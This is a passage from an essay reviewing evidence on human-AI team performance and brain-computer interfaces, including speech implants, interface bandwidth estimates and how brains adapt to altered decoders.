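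The meta-analysis used a measure called Hedges' *g* to combine results as different as diagnoses and house-price estimates. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how much individual scores usually differ from the average. People working with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 41 percent of pairs would beat the average score of the better partner.

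The average hides a large difference between two kinds of case. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One of the underlying studies found both patterns using the same interface and the same 73 percent accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
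| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The bird result is impressive because 90 is higher than any average of 81 and 73. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one have no good way of knowing when the AI is wrong.

This is bad news for the human participant, since the category in which people do better shrinks as machines improve. But there are reasons for caution. The experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain. About 85 percent of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed list of options, and on the few open-ended tasks, such as writing, the combinations did slightly better (*g* of 0.19, though this could be chance). The inclusion rules also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, which are the ones Licklider and Engelbart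 would have wanted to see. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, also points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect in either direction.

### When to overrule the machine

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive the conditions under which a human-machine pair is more accurate than either member alone. They assume that the pair accepts any answer the person and the machine agree on, so only their disagreements affect whether it does better. When the pair sides with the person, the person must be right more often than wrong, and the same must hold for the machine when the pair sides with it. If the machine is the more accurate of the two, meeting the condition for the person is enough.

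They applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's. The clinicians in all three had started out more accurate than the AI, though in one study by only a percentage point. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the final decisions never matched it. For example, radiologists reading knee scans got 76 percent right on their own and 77 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 80 percent. Five of the seven studies simulated the AI, but the meta-analysis found the same pattern.

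Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", and suggest that a much stronger machine can discourage people from correcting it. But their own counts point to clinicians trusting themselves too much. In the four failures, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer about two-thirds of the time, while those who were right when the AI was wrong gave in only about 14 percent of the time.

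The better the machine gets, the harder it is for a person to improve its results by overruling it. A person might catch half of a machine's mistakes and wrongly overrule 2 percent of its correct answers. If the machine is right in 800 cases out of 1,000, the person fixes 100 errors and introduces 16. If the machine is right in 990 cases, the same person, with the same skill, fixes five errors and introduces about 20, so the pair makes about 15 more errors than the machine would alone.

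### Newer models

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed their 2024 meta-analysis with a second one, published in *AutoAnalysis* and limited to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They had AI agents search for the studies, read them and extract the numbers. The agents found 420 eligible papers with 1,955 comparisons. As in the first meta-analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

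The newer gap is larger than the old one, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't show that people have become a bigger burden. Only 171 of the comparisons measured the AI on its own. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also excluded anything that had not passed peer review, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies have produced the same overall result.

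Two other 2026 studies, by overlapping teams, help explain why it is so hard to do better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same questions, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting lies. The volunteers' majority answer was right on 49.9 percent of the test questions, and the model's answer was right on 68.9 percent. A program then chose between the two answers to each question based on how confident each side was. It scored 69.3 percent, which is about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model got alone.

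People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions. A program that asked a person on exactly those questions would have scored about 78 percent, much better than this one did. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested harder questions, on which people and machines were more evenly matched. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was being deceptive. Committees of three people got 62.5 percent right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3 percent. Picking the correct answer whenever either source gave it would have scored 78 percent, but 260 setups for choosing between the answers did slightly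 worse on average than using the better source alone.

In the same study, one group saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet before giving their own. The answers were in random order, each with a short argument. On questions that Sonnet got right by itself, people did better than unaided committees. On questions that it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7 percent to 20.6 percent. In one set of questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They weren't told which answer was Sonnet's top one, but its argument for that answer was presumably the strongest.

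This result is awkward for anyone who thinks a closer connection must be better. The people were useful because they made different mistakes from the machine, and after seeing its answers they made more of the mistakes it made. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But a link that feeds a machine's ideas straight into a person's thinking would presumably make independent judgement harder.

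### Where people still add something

In the same study, people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's than two different models' mistakes overlapped with each other. A referee who always picked the right answer when one was available would therefore have gained more from adding people to a model than from adding Google's Gemini to Sonnet. The questions favoured people, since Shi and colleagues had deliberately left out tasks that models already did well, but people who scored slightly below the model still knew things that a second model did not.

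In at least one recent experiment, a person and a language model did better together than either did without the other. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested decisions about managing stock when demand is uncertain. A conventional algorithm made a recommendation, and then a person, a language model, or a language model followed by a person made the decision. Averaged over three scenarios, the teams of person and model scored 0.534 on the study's performance measure, about 10 percent higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the other two arrangements. The gain is unlikely to be due to the particular people who took part, but three scenarios are too few to show how often it would appear in practice.

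Dividing the work may help too. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better relative to the stronger partner when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In most of the earlier experiments, both did the whole task and the person then chose between the answers. Only three assigned separate parts in advance. The 2026 result is a correlation, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it fits Licklider's original proposal, in which the computer did the calculations and the scientist didn't have to repeat them as a check.

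Practice might matter even more. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical participant had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct, and so could not learn when to trust the machine. Only ten of the papers included any such feedback. When people got both feedback and the AI's explanations, combinations tended to beat the better partner (*g* of 0.3, though the interval included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better partner (−0.31). None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so this is only a promising lead.

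Moravec's participant would work with the machine for years and get plenty of feedback, so these short experiments probably underestimate what such a person could do. The experiments also used screens and keyboards, and mostly ordinary volunteers instead of experts. But the machine would also improve during those years, and the person would have to keep up with its changing weaknesses.

Average accuracy may be the wrong test when a few errors matter more than all the others. Vaccaro and colleagues give the examples of radiology and bail decisions, where it can be worth keeping a person who slightly lowers average accuracy but catches the rare disaster. In 2010 Vinge took a similar idea much further, suggesting that machines might never overcome some of their disadvantages compared with biological life, and that even superhuman beings should be glad to have ordinary humans around as an "all-purpose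 backup". A backup is useful because it doesn't fail together with the thing it backs up, so this is a better reason for some people to stay unconnected to machines than for everyone to connect.

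## How much information an interface can carry

Nearly all of those experiments connected people to machines through a screen and a keyboard or mouse. A direct link to the brain might change the results if it carried much more information than hands and eyes do. So far the best speech implants carry less information than a good typist's hands, and researchers disagree about how much more the brain's own limits will allow.

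### From electrode to sentence

The best-documented user of a speech implant is a man whom researchers call T15. He has ALS, which has left him paralysed and very hard to understand when he speaks. In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids of electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe what happens when he tries to say something:

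1. The 256 electrodes pick up voltage changes from nearby neurons, and the equipment measures each electrode 30,000 times a second.
2. A computer filters out the noise. For each electrode it counts the sharp dips in voltage that usually mean a neuron has fired, and it measures the overall strength of the signal. This leaves 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for silence and for each of the 39 speech sounds of American English.
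4. Language models work out the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, where T15 can correct them. A synthetic voice that resembles his own from before the illness can read them aloud.

The neural network in step 3 has to learn from examples. T15 tries to say sentences that appear on the screen, and the network learns to match his brain activity to the sounds in those sentences. For cursor control, he imagines moving his right hand, and another decoder turns his brain activity into the cursor's speed and direction. A similar decoder can drive a robotic arm.

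The electrodes sit where the brain prepares movements of the lips, tongue and jaw, so they pick up what T15 is trying to say, which is much less than what he is thinking.

### Where the electrodes go

Electrodes inside the cortex can pick up individual neurons, which gives the best signal. They also carry the most risk, because surgeons have to open the skull and insert them into the brain. T15's wires come out through his skin to a connector on his skull, and his carers spend about 20 minutes a day setting up the system. But after 19 months, more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each grid were still detecting active neurons.

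Surgeons can also lay a thin sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain. The sheet doesn't penetrate the tissue, but it loses some detail because each electrode picks up the combined activity of many thousands of neurons. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a person with ALS who used such a sheet to give a computer six spoken commands for three months without recalibrating it. Another person with ALS used an implant at home for about seven years.

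Doctors can thread electrodes through a vein in the neck into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex without opening the skull. The electrodes can only go where a vessel is large enough, and the vessel wall keeps them away from the neurons, so users have mostly had a few simple commands. Blood clots are a possible complication.

Sensors worn on the head need no surgery, but the skull and scalp blur the signal so much that each sensor picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. The signal is good enough for a user to choose among a few options, but only slowly.

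### Counting the bits

The usual formula for the information in a choice, named after the neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw, allows for both the number of options and the errors. If a user picks one of *N* equally likely options and the device gets it right with probability *P*, each choice carries

log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)) bits.

*Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies this to a system that needs no surgery and lets the user choose one of ten targets every four seconds. If the system never makes a mistake, each choice carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the rate is 0.83 bits per second. If one choice in ten is wrong, the rate falls by about a quarter, to 0.63 bits per second.

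The formula works badly for language because words are not equally likely. After "thank you very", almost anyone can guess the next word. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use a classic estimate that English carries about one bit per character after accounting for what a reader could guess. A good typist at 120 words a minute, with five characters to a word, therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

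A word carries about 6 bits if you count the space after it, so a person talking at 150 words a minute produces about 15 bits per second. A speech implant reached 62 words a minute in 2023 but got 23.8 percent of the words wrong, according to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field. Without errors, it would have carried about 6 bits per second, so its true rate was lower.

Some published figures for speech are much higher. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites one estimate of 39 bits per second for the information in the sounds and another of 13 for the information in the words, which is closer to what a listener learns.

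A small vocabulary can make an implant look better than it is. In *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) compare two hypothetical devices for a user who may want to say any of 1,000 equally likely words. The first decodes only 50 of the words but does so with perfect accuracy, while the second covers all 1,000 but gets half of them wrong. Because the first is useless for 95 percent of what the user wants to say, it conveys an average of only 0.28 bits per word, compared with 3.98 for the second.

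An interface can produce more words per minute and still carry less information. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists a system with electrodes on the brain's surface that produced 90.9 words a minute when the user chose among 50 set phrases, and 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Choosing one of 50 phrases gives at most 5.6 bits, however many words the phrase contains. If the phrases average five words, 90.9 words a minute comes to about 1.7 bits per second. The 1,024-word mode could carry nearly 5 bits per second, though it was helped by test sentences that had each appeared about seven times in the training data.

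### What people have achieved

T15 used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, including time when it was on but idle. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, or about 5.6 bits per second before allowing for errors. By his own strict ratings, 53 percent of the sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13 percent, and 26 percent were mostly right. When he read sentences aloud from a screen, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right at 30.6 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, it got 96.5 percent right at 49.7 words a minute.

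He had managed 6.3 words a minute with a mouse that he moved with his head, so the implant made him about nine times as fast. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives 36 words a minute as the average for phone typing, which would make him faster than most people on their phones. But he is still far slower than ordinary conversation, and one person's results may not carry over to others.

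The headline speed has not risen since 2023, but accuracy has improved, and T15 can now use the system without researchers in the room. Some of the accuracy comes from the language models, which can fill in a predictable word when the signal is poor. They help much less with a surname or an unusual request, so the remaining errors are probably in the words that carry the most information.

Silent mouthing still takes effort, and some people with paralysis would find it easier just to think the words. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz and colleagues tested whether imagined words could be decoded, with four participants. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, their decoder got at best about 74 percent of imagined words right. The brain activity looked like a weaker version of that for attempted speech, which helps explain why the decoder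 worked and why it made so many mistakes. The decoder also picked up some inner speech that participants had not meant to send, so the researchers tried keeping it off until the user thought the password "chitty chitty bang bang".

For cursor control, T15 reached 2.9 bits per second on a grid of 196 small squares. Picking one square out of 196 conveys about 7.6 bits, so this rate equals a correct choice roughly every 2.6 seconds. An eye tracker reached only 0.8 bits per second on the same grid. With 36 larger squares, however, the eye tracker reached 2.6 bits per second and the implant 1.7, and T15 mostly used his eyes for the system's own menus. Neuralink reported 8 bits per second for Arbaugh in 2024, on its own version of the grid test.

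*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study, used a different pointing test. It measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for an ordinary mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for the Brainfingers headband, which needs no surgery. The typing and reading rates in the table below come from Zheng and Meister.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pointing with the Brainfingers headband | 0.3–0.5 |
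| T15 moving a cursor | 2.9 |
| T15 speaking at home, before errors | about 5.6 |
| Pointing with a mouse | 4.8–6.4 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Talking at 150 words a minute | 15 |
| Reading | 28–45 |

In 1993 Vinge suggested that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. At 6 bits a word, that is 1,000 words a minute. He was right that a slow link would be valuable, but he greatly overestimated the speed needed. T15 has kept a full-time job using about 6 bits per second. At one bit per character, the 1.96 million words he produced in nearly two years come to about 1.5 megabytes.

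Vinge also thought direct links were feasible at low data rates because people learn flexibly enough that the electrodes might not need to reach exactly the right neurons. Later results mostly support this, although software now does much of the learning.

### Sending information into the brain

Vinge thought a faster link could run through the optic nerve, which might accept about 1 million bits per second. Engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place "an enormous web of electrodes with exquisite precision". Adding a new path to the brain would be harder still, and he said that simply inserting a grid of receivers would not work. He suggested putting the grid in place while the brain was still forming, and proposed trying this on animal embryos.

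Nobody has come close to a million useful bits per second, but implants have begun to restore some sight. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 38 people with damaged central vision received a chip under the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sends the image to the chip as infrared light. After a year, 26 of the 32 people still in the trial could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. This is a success after decades of disappointment, although the glasses also magnify the image. The chip has 378 pixels, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres.

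Touch has needed even less information. In *A Brain-Computer Interface That Evokes Tactile Sensations Improves Robotic Arm Control* (2021), Flesher and colleagues worked with a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. When they stimulated the part of his cortex that handles touch, he could feel the robot's hand grip an object. Although the signal was crude, his median time for moving an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2, presumably because he no longer had to judge the grip by eye.

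Memory is the most interesting case for intelligence amplification, and the results are modest. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, studied 25 epilepsy patients with electrodes already in their brains. While the patients read lists of words, a computer monitored their brain activity and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe when the activity suggested that they were about to forget a word. This raised recall by about 15 percent, so someone who would have remembered 20 words might remember 23. The location of the stimulation matters a great deal, since memory got worse when Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and the area next to it in 49 patients.

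Participants in both experiments saw the words, and the current affected how well their brains stored them. Nobody has yet used an implant to give a person a new fact.

The difficulty for engineers would be knowing which neurons to change, and how, so that the data became something the person knew. The amount of data would not be an obstacle. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in about 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would learn less than four gigabytes, which an office network cable could carry in about half a minute.

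Reading an intended word is much easier than reading the thought behind it, because by the time T15 tries to say "water", his brain has already reduced whatever he was thinking to a short sequence of movements. English has only about 39 sounds, so a decoder can learn them all from examples. If the decoder makes a mistake, T15 sees the wrong word and corrects it.

A thought has no such alphabet. Your knowledge of water probably involves neurons in many parts of the brain, connected in ways that depend on everything you have learned about rain, taps and swimming. The same pattern in somebody else's brain might mean nothing. Each electrode also excites many neurons at once, including plenty that have nothing to do with water. The researchers could check the result only by asking what you now believed, and you might not notice an error, since a false belief feels the same as a true one.

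Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, considers transferring a skill by copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and sense of touch, as well as the way that person corrects mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice, but Jiang doubts that it could replace practice. He leaves open whether engineers could write facts and abstract ideas directly into the brain, which Vinge's participant would need in order to wake up with a proof.

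### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister think the brain limits the output side too. They argue that people do almost everything at roughly 10 bits per second. If they are right, a better implant could bring T15 up to the speed of ordinary conversation, but it would hardly make a healthy person any faster.

They pick a task, count the different actions that would change its outcome, and work out how quickly a person chooses among them. In typing, a yawn doesn't count, and neither does how hard the typist hits a key, because the text comes out the same. Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so they also look for tasks in which people take in information without having to act on it immediately.

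Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives one measure of how fast a person can take in information. The player studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and solves it from memory. A scrambled cube can be in about 2⁶⁵ positions, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. In another contest, a champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second.

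The figures in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits per second for reacting to flashing lights to as much as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough estimate. Even 50 is far below the roughly 1.6 billion bits per second that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output at about 100 million to one, and they acknowledge that nobody can explain it.

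In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister call the feeling that we have far more going on inside than we can express the "Musk illusion". You could think about any one of a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though you could think about all of them. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes were used, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

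This would make it harder for people to keep pace with machines by increasing the interface's bandwidth, but it would have little effect on Engelbart's kind of IA, which tries to get more out of each thing the person does.

Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher information rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). A person walking over rocks constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without consciously choosing to.

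Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, roughly estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 major groups of joints with ten possible positions each, updated ten times a second. The estimate treats every combination of positions as equally likely, which is far from true of real bodies, so the true figure is lower. It still suggests that a high-bandwidth link could be very useful for controlling a robotic body. Such a link would help users do more, but it is much less clear that it would help them understand more, since people who can walk generally can't explain how they keep their balance.

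Angle works for Paradromics, which makes high-bandwidth implants, so he has a commercial reason to want them to be necessary. But his best argument is technical. An implant may need to record a great deal of brain activity to find the few bits the user intends, just as a speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. T15's system makes 7.68 million measurements a second and turns them into about 6 bits. More electrodes could therefore make implants more accurate even if Zheng and Meister are right, but that is no reason to expect the user to go faster than a healthy speaker.

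Jiang largely accepts the estimate and proposes an explanation: the brain makes a few high-level choices each second, and the body and lower parts of the nervous system work out the details. When you turn one face of a Rubik's cube, for example, you decide on the turn, and your fingers handle the grip. He suspects that brains evolved to run at the speed of bodies. Mammal brains have grown several-thousandfold in volume over evolution, but the timing of their electrical rhythms has stayed much the same.

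He also points out that a word may be active in the brain only because the user considered it and rejected it. Somebody therefore has to confirm which words to send, which takes time. On this view, better implants will bring large gains at first and much smaller ones later. An IA device that skipped the confirmation could be faster, but much of what it sent might be the software's guess about what the user meant.

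Still, Jiang notes that all the measurements come from people using natural bodies and ordinary tools, so the results cannot rule out a faster stream of ideas inside the brain. Neurons don't obviously prevent one. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons that makes simple decisions much as monkeys do, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. Meister finds it a deep mystery that people cannot think a thousand thoughts in parallel. If the limit comes from how the brain is organised, engineers might one day find a way around it, but for now they wouldn't know what to change.

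The figure of ten bits per second is also less informative about thinking than it seems. It is a reasonable estimate of how fast people choose what to do or say, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how fast they understand. A chess player may consider a position for ten minutes and then choose one of 32 legal moves, which is 5 bits at most. The method records less than a hundredth of a bit per second, even though the player was thinking the whole time. Angle makes the same point with Hamlet, who spends a whole soliloquy on a choice between two options.

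Today's implants cannot settle the dispute, because all of them are slower than ordinary speech. The body can account for part of the delay, since T15 went from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make sounds. If users level off at around 150 words a minute as the devices improve, that would suggest Zheng and Meister are right. If a user sustained a much higher speed on text that the software couldn't predict, that would be the first good evidence that Musk's bandwidth problem is real.

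## How fast a brain can learn to use a new link

T15's implant has an easier task than the link of a participant in Moravec's sense would have, because the 39 sounds of English don't change from year to year. The participant would have to keep using the link while the machine at the other end changed. A link that takes six months to master would be of little use if the machine changed every three months.

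### Two learners

In every BCI, the user's brain and the software that decodes its signals both learn. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) describes several ways to train them. Engineers can fit the decoder once and let the user get used to it, refit it after each period of practice, or let the user and decoder learn at the same time.

Users can do a lot of the learning themselves. T18, a man with a spinal cord injury, types by trying to move his paralyzed fingers. His implant distinguishes 30 finger movements, three for each finger, which together operate a standard keyboard. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, he began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice. The engineers kept the decoder's design fixed and recalibrated it daily only to correct for drift in the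 signals. Its accuracy stayed level while he sped up, so most of the gain probably came from his learning, though the decoder also had more training data by the end.

*The Cybathlon BCI race* describes how two paralysed people prepared for the BCI race at the Cybathlon, an international competition. Their trainers thought the field paid too much attention to the decoder, so they worked on the user, the decoder and the game together. *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* reports that another Cybathlon competitor, who used a device that reads signals from the scalp, performed as well as before after more than a year without it, with no recalibration. A person who has learned to use a link can apparently keep the skill for a long time, at least if the link doesn't change.

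When the user and the decoder adapt at the same time, they can overcorrect. Suppose the cursor lands 10 centimetres to the right of the target. You aim 10 centimetres further left next time, but the decoder also shifts everything 10 centimetres left. The cursor now lands 10 centimetres to the left of the target, you both correct again, and it returns to where it started. If you correct a share *a* of each error and the decoder corrects a share *b*, each round multiplies the error by 1 − *a* − *b*. The error disappears after one round if both shares are one half, never shrinks if both are 1, and grows if both are above 1.

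*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, warns of such unstable loops but says that learning together can be faster. It also says that users sometimes improve by finding a mental trick that produces the right output but doesn't resemble normal speech activity.

It can also be hard to tell whether the user or the decoder did the learning. Madduri and colleagues had people control a device with muscle signals while the decoder adapted, and showed that the decoder's learning rate affected both performance and how people behaved. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, replies that this method recovers how the user and decoder behave together but does not, in general, determine how the user adapts. A company could therefore show that its users perform better every month without knowing whether they had learned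 anything.

One solution is to keep the decoder fixed. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues from theory that the user and decoder can then perform as well as possible together with only the user learning, provided the decoder is the right one. Otherwise, they may do worse however long the user practises.

### Monkeys with a scrambled cursor

Researchers can change the decoder on purpose to find out what a brain learns easily. *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) tested this in two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey moved a cursor to one of eight targets for a juice reward, using signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in its motor cortex. In a release from NIH, the US medical research agency, Sadtler compared using the altered decoder to using a computer mouse that someone has turned upside down in your hand, except that the mouse is inside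 your brain.

The experiment depends on neurons not varying independently. Two neurons might, for example, almost always become active and fall quiet together. A decoder could move the cursor left when both are active and right when both are quiet. If researchers swap left and right, the monkey can still control the cursor by switching the same two patterns. But if the new decoder moves the cursor left only when the first neuron is active and the second is quiet, the monkey has to produce a pattern that its brain hardly ever produces.

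With about 90 electrodes, activity could in principle vary in about 90 independent ways. Sadtler and colleagues found that about ten combined patterns captured most of the variation the neurons shared. They then altered the decoder in two ways. In some sessions they shuffled the effects of the ten patterns on the cursor, which left the patterns usable. In others they shuffled which electrodes counted towards which pattern, so that good control required new patterns. They chose changes of both kinds that were about equally disruptive at first.

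The monkeys then had several hundred attempts to adapt. They generally regained good control in the 42 sessions that allowed them to reuse old patterns, but mostly did not in the 54 that required new ones. When the original decoder returned, one monkey was clumsier after the sessions that allowed reuse than after the others, a sign that it had learned something in them. The second monkey showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance.

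Recovery was not always complete. In one session, a monkey hit every target in an average of 0.88 seconds with the original decoder. Just after the change, it hit only 18 percent of them and took 3.73 seconds when it succeeded. After learning, it hit every target again but needed 1.88 seconds, about twice as long as before. A later analysis, which added a third monkey, suggested that recovery was incomplete because the animals produced almost no new patterns of neural activity, even when new ones would have helped. Instead, they reused their existing patterns for different movements.

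Over weeks and months of altered decoders, the monkeys did not get any better at learning new ones, which is particularly discouraging for a participant who has to adapt repeatedly. The monkeys faced a different change each time, chosen to be awkward, so a person with a sensible series of upgrades might do better. But this is the closest thing to a test of repeated adaptation.

This limit becomes less strict with more practice. Members of the same group later gave monkeys several days to learn instead of a few hours, and the animals developed new activity patterns that let them control the cursor. Because the researchers had designed the decoder, they knew what each pattern would do and could show that the new patterns caused the improvement. In people, *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) also found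 that learning to use a BCI changed the overall pattern of activity across the scalp, though scalp signals are much too coarse to show individual neurons.

*Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (University of Pittsburgh, 2025) reports that the order of the patterns is also hard to change. Most people can sign their name without thinking, but they would find it very difficult to make the same strokes in reverse order, although every stroke is familiar. The researchers set monkeys a similar challenge with the natural sequences of activity in their motor cortex. The monkeys could see on a screen how they were doing and earned a reward for success, but they found it nearly impossible to run a sequence backwards or deviate from it.

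In Pecchia's *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, Byron Yu, one of the study's leaders, says the sequences are "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale". They might still change over days, as the patterns did. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, compares the limit to the plateau people reach after hours of practising a tennis serve.

Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) studied monkeys that learned an altered decoder and then went back to the familiar one. Their neural activity during the familiar task was better suited to the altered decoder than it had been before they learned it, yet they did the familiar task just as well. A participant might therefore be able to learn several links without losing the earlier ones.

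All of this concerns the control of movement. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that thought may work the same way: people may quickly recombine ideas they already have but only slowly form ideas of a new kind. If so, weak superhumanity would be much easier to join than strong superhumanity. Nobody has tested their speculation, and moving a cursor is very different from having an idea.

### Extra thumbs and extra senses

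Patients with implants are mostly regaining abilities they have lost, whereas a participant would be gaining one that nobody has had. The best evidence on gaining a new ability comes from devices worn outside the body.

The designer Dani Clode's Third Thumb is a robotic thumb that straps on beside the little finger. The wearer moves it by pressing down with the big toes. In 2021 Paulina Kieliba, Tamar Makin and colleagues at University College London reported on 20 people who trained with it for five days, wearing it for two to six hours a day. In that time they learned to pick up several objects with one hand and to build a tower of blocks with the thumb while doing sums.

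However, the thumb relies on existing functions. Using it leaves the toes unavailable for much else. Brain scans also showed that the activity patterns for the natural fingers of that hand had become less distinct from one another, though this change had largely faded when some of the participants came back about a week later. Less distinct patterns don't prove that the hand works any worse, but they suggest that the brain made room for the thumb in the space it already used for the hand.

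Attention can be a limit too. In 2018 Christian Peñaloza and Shuichi Nishio asked 15 volunteers to balance a ball on a board with their own hands while using a brain-signal cap to make a robotic third arm grasp a bottle. Only about half could do both well. For the rest, controlling the robotic arm apparently took attention away from balancing the ball.

New senses seem to take longer. Researchers at Osnabrück in Germany built a belt of small vibrating motors in which the motor nearest north always buzzes. In their first study, published in 2005, four people wore it for six weeks. Two said their experience of space had changed, so that they felt where places were, while the other two still mostly just felt the buzzing. The sample was small and the evidence partly self-reported, but the study gives some reason to doubt that everyone would, with enough practice, come to use a new channel into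 the brain without noticing the signal itself.

### A link present from the start

Vinge's proposed embryo experiments would avoid the difficulty of adding a fast link to an adult brain. An adult's visual system, for example, has already organised itself around two eyes, but a brain that formed with the link in place might organise itself around the link too. Vinge expected no success in the first years, but thought the work might eventually produce animals with "additional sense paths and interesting intellectual abilities".

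Cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, provide the best human evidence that timing matters. In 2002 Anu Sharma and colleagues measured how quickly the brain responded to sound in 104 children born deaf who later received implants. Children who got them before the age of about three and a half usually responded as quickly as hearing children of the same age, while those who got them after seven usually did not. Adults who lose their hearing after learning to speak often do well with the same device, presumably because their brains organised themselves around sound when they were young.

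This supports half of Vinge's idea by showing that a young brain can make far better use of an artificial signal than an older brain that has never had one. But the implant restores a sense that the brain was already prepared for, through an existing nerve, whereas Vinge wanted to add a path that evolution had not provided.

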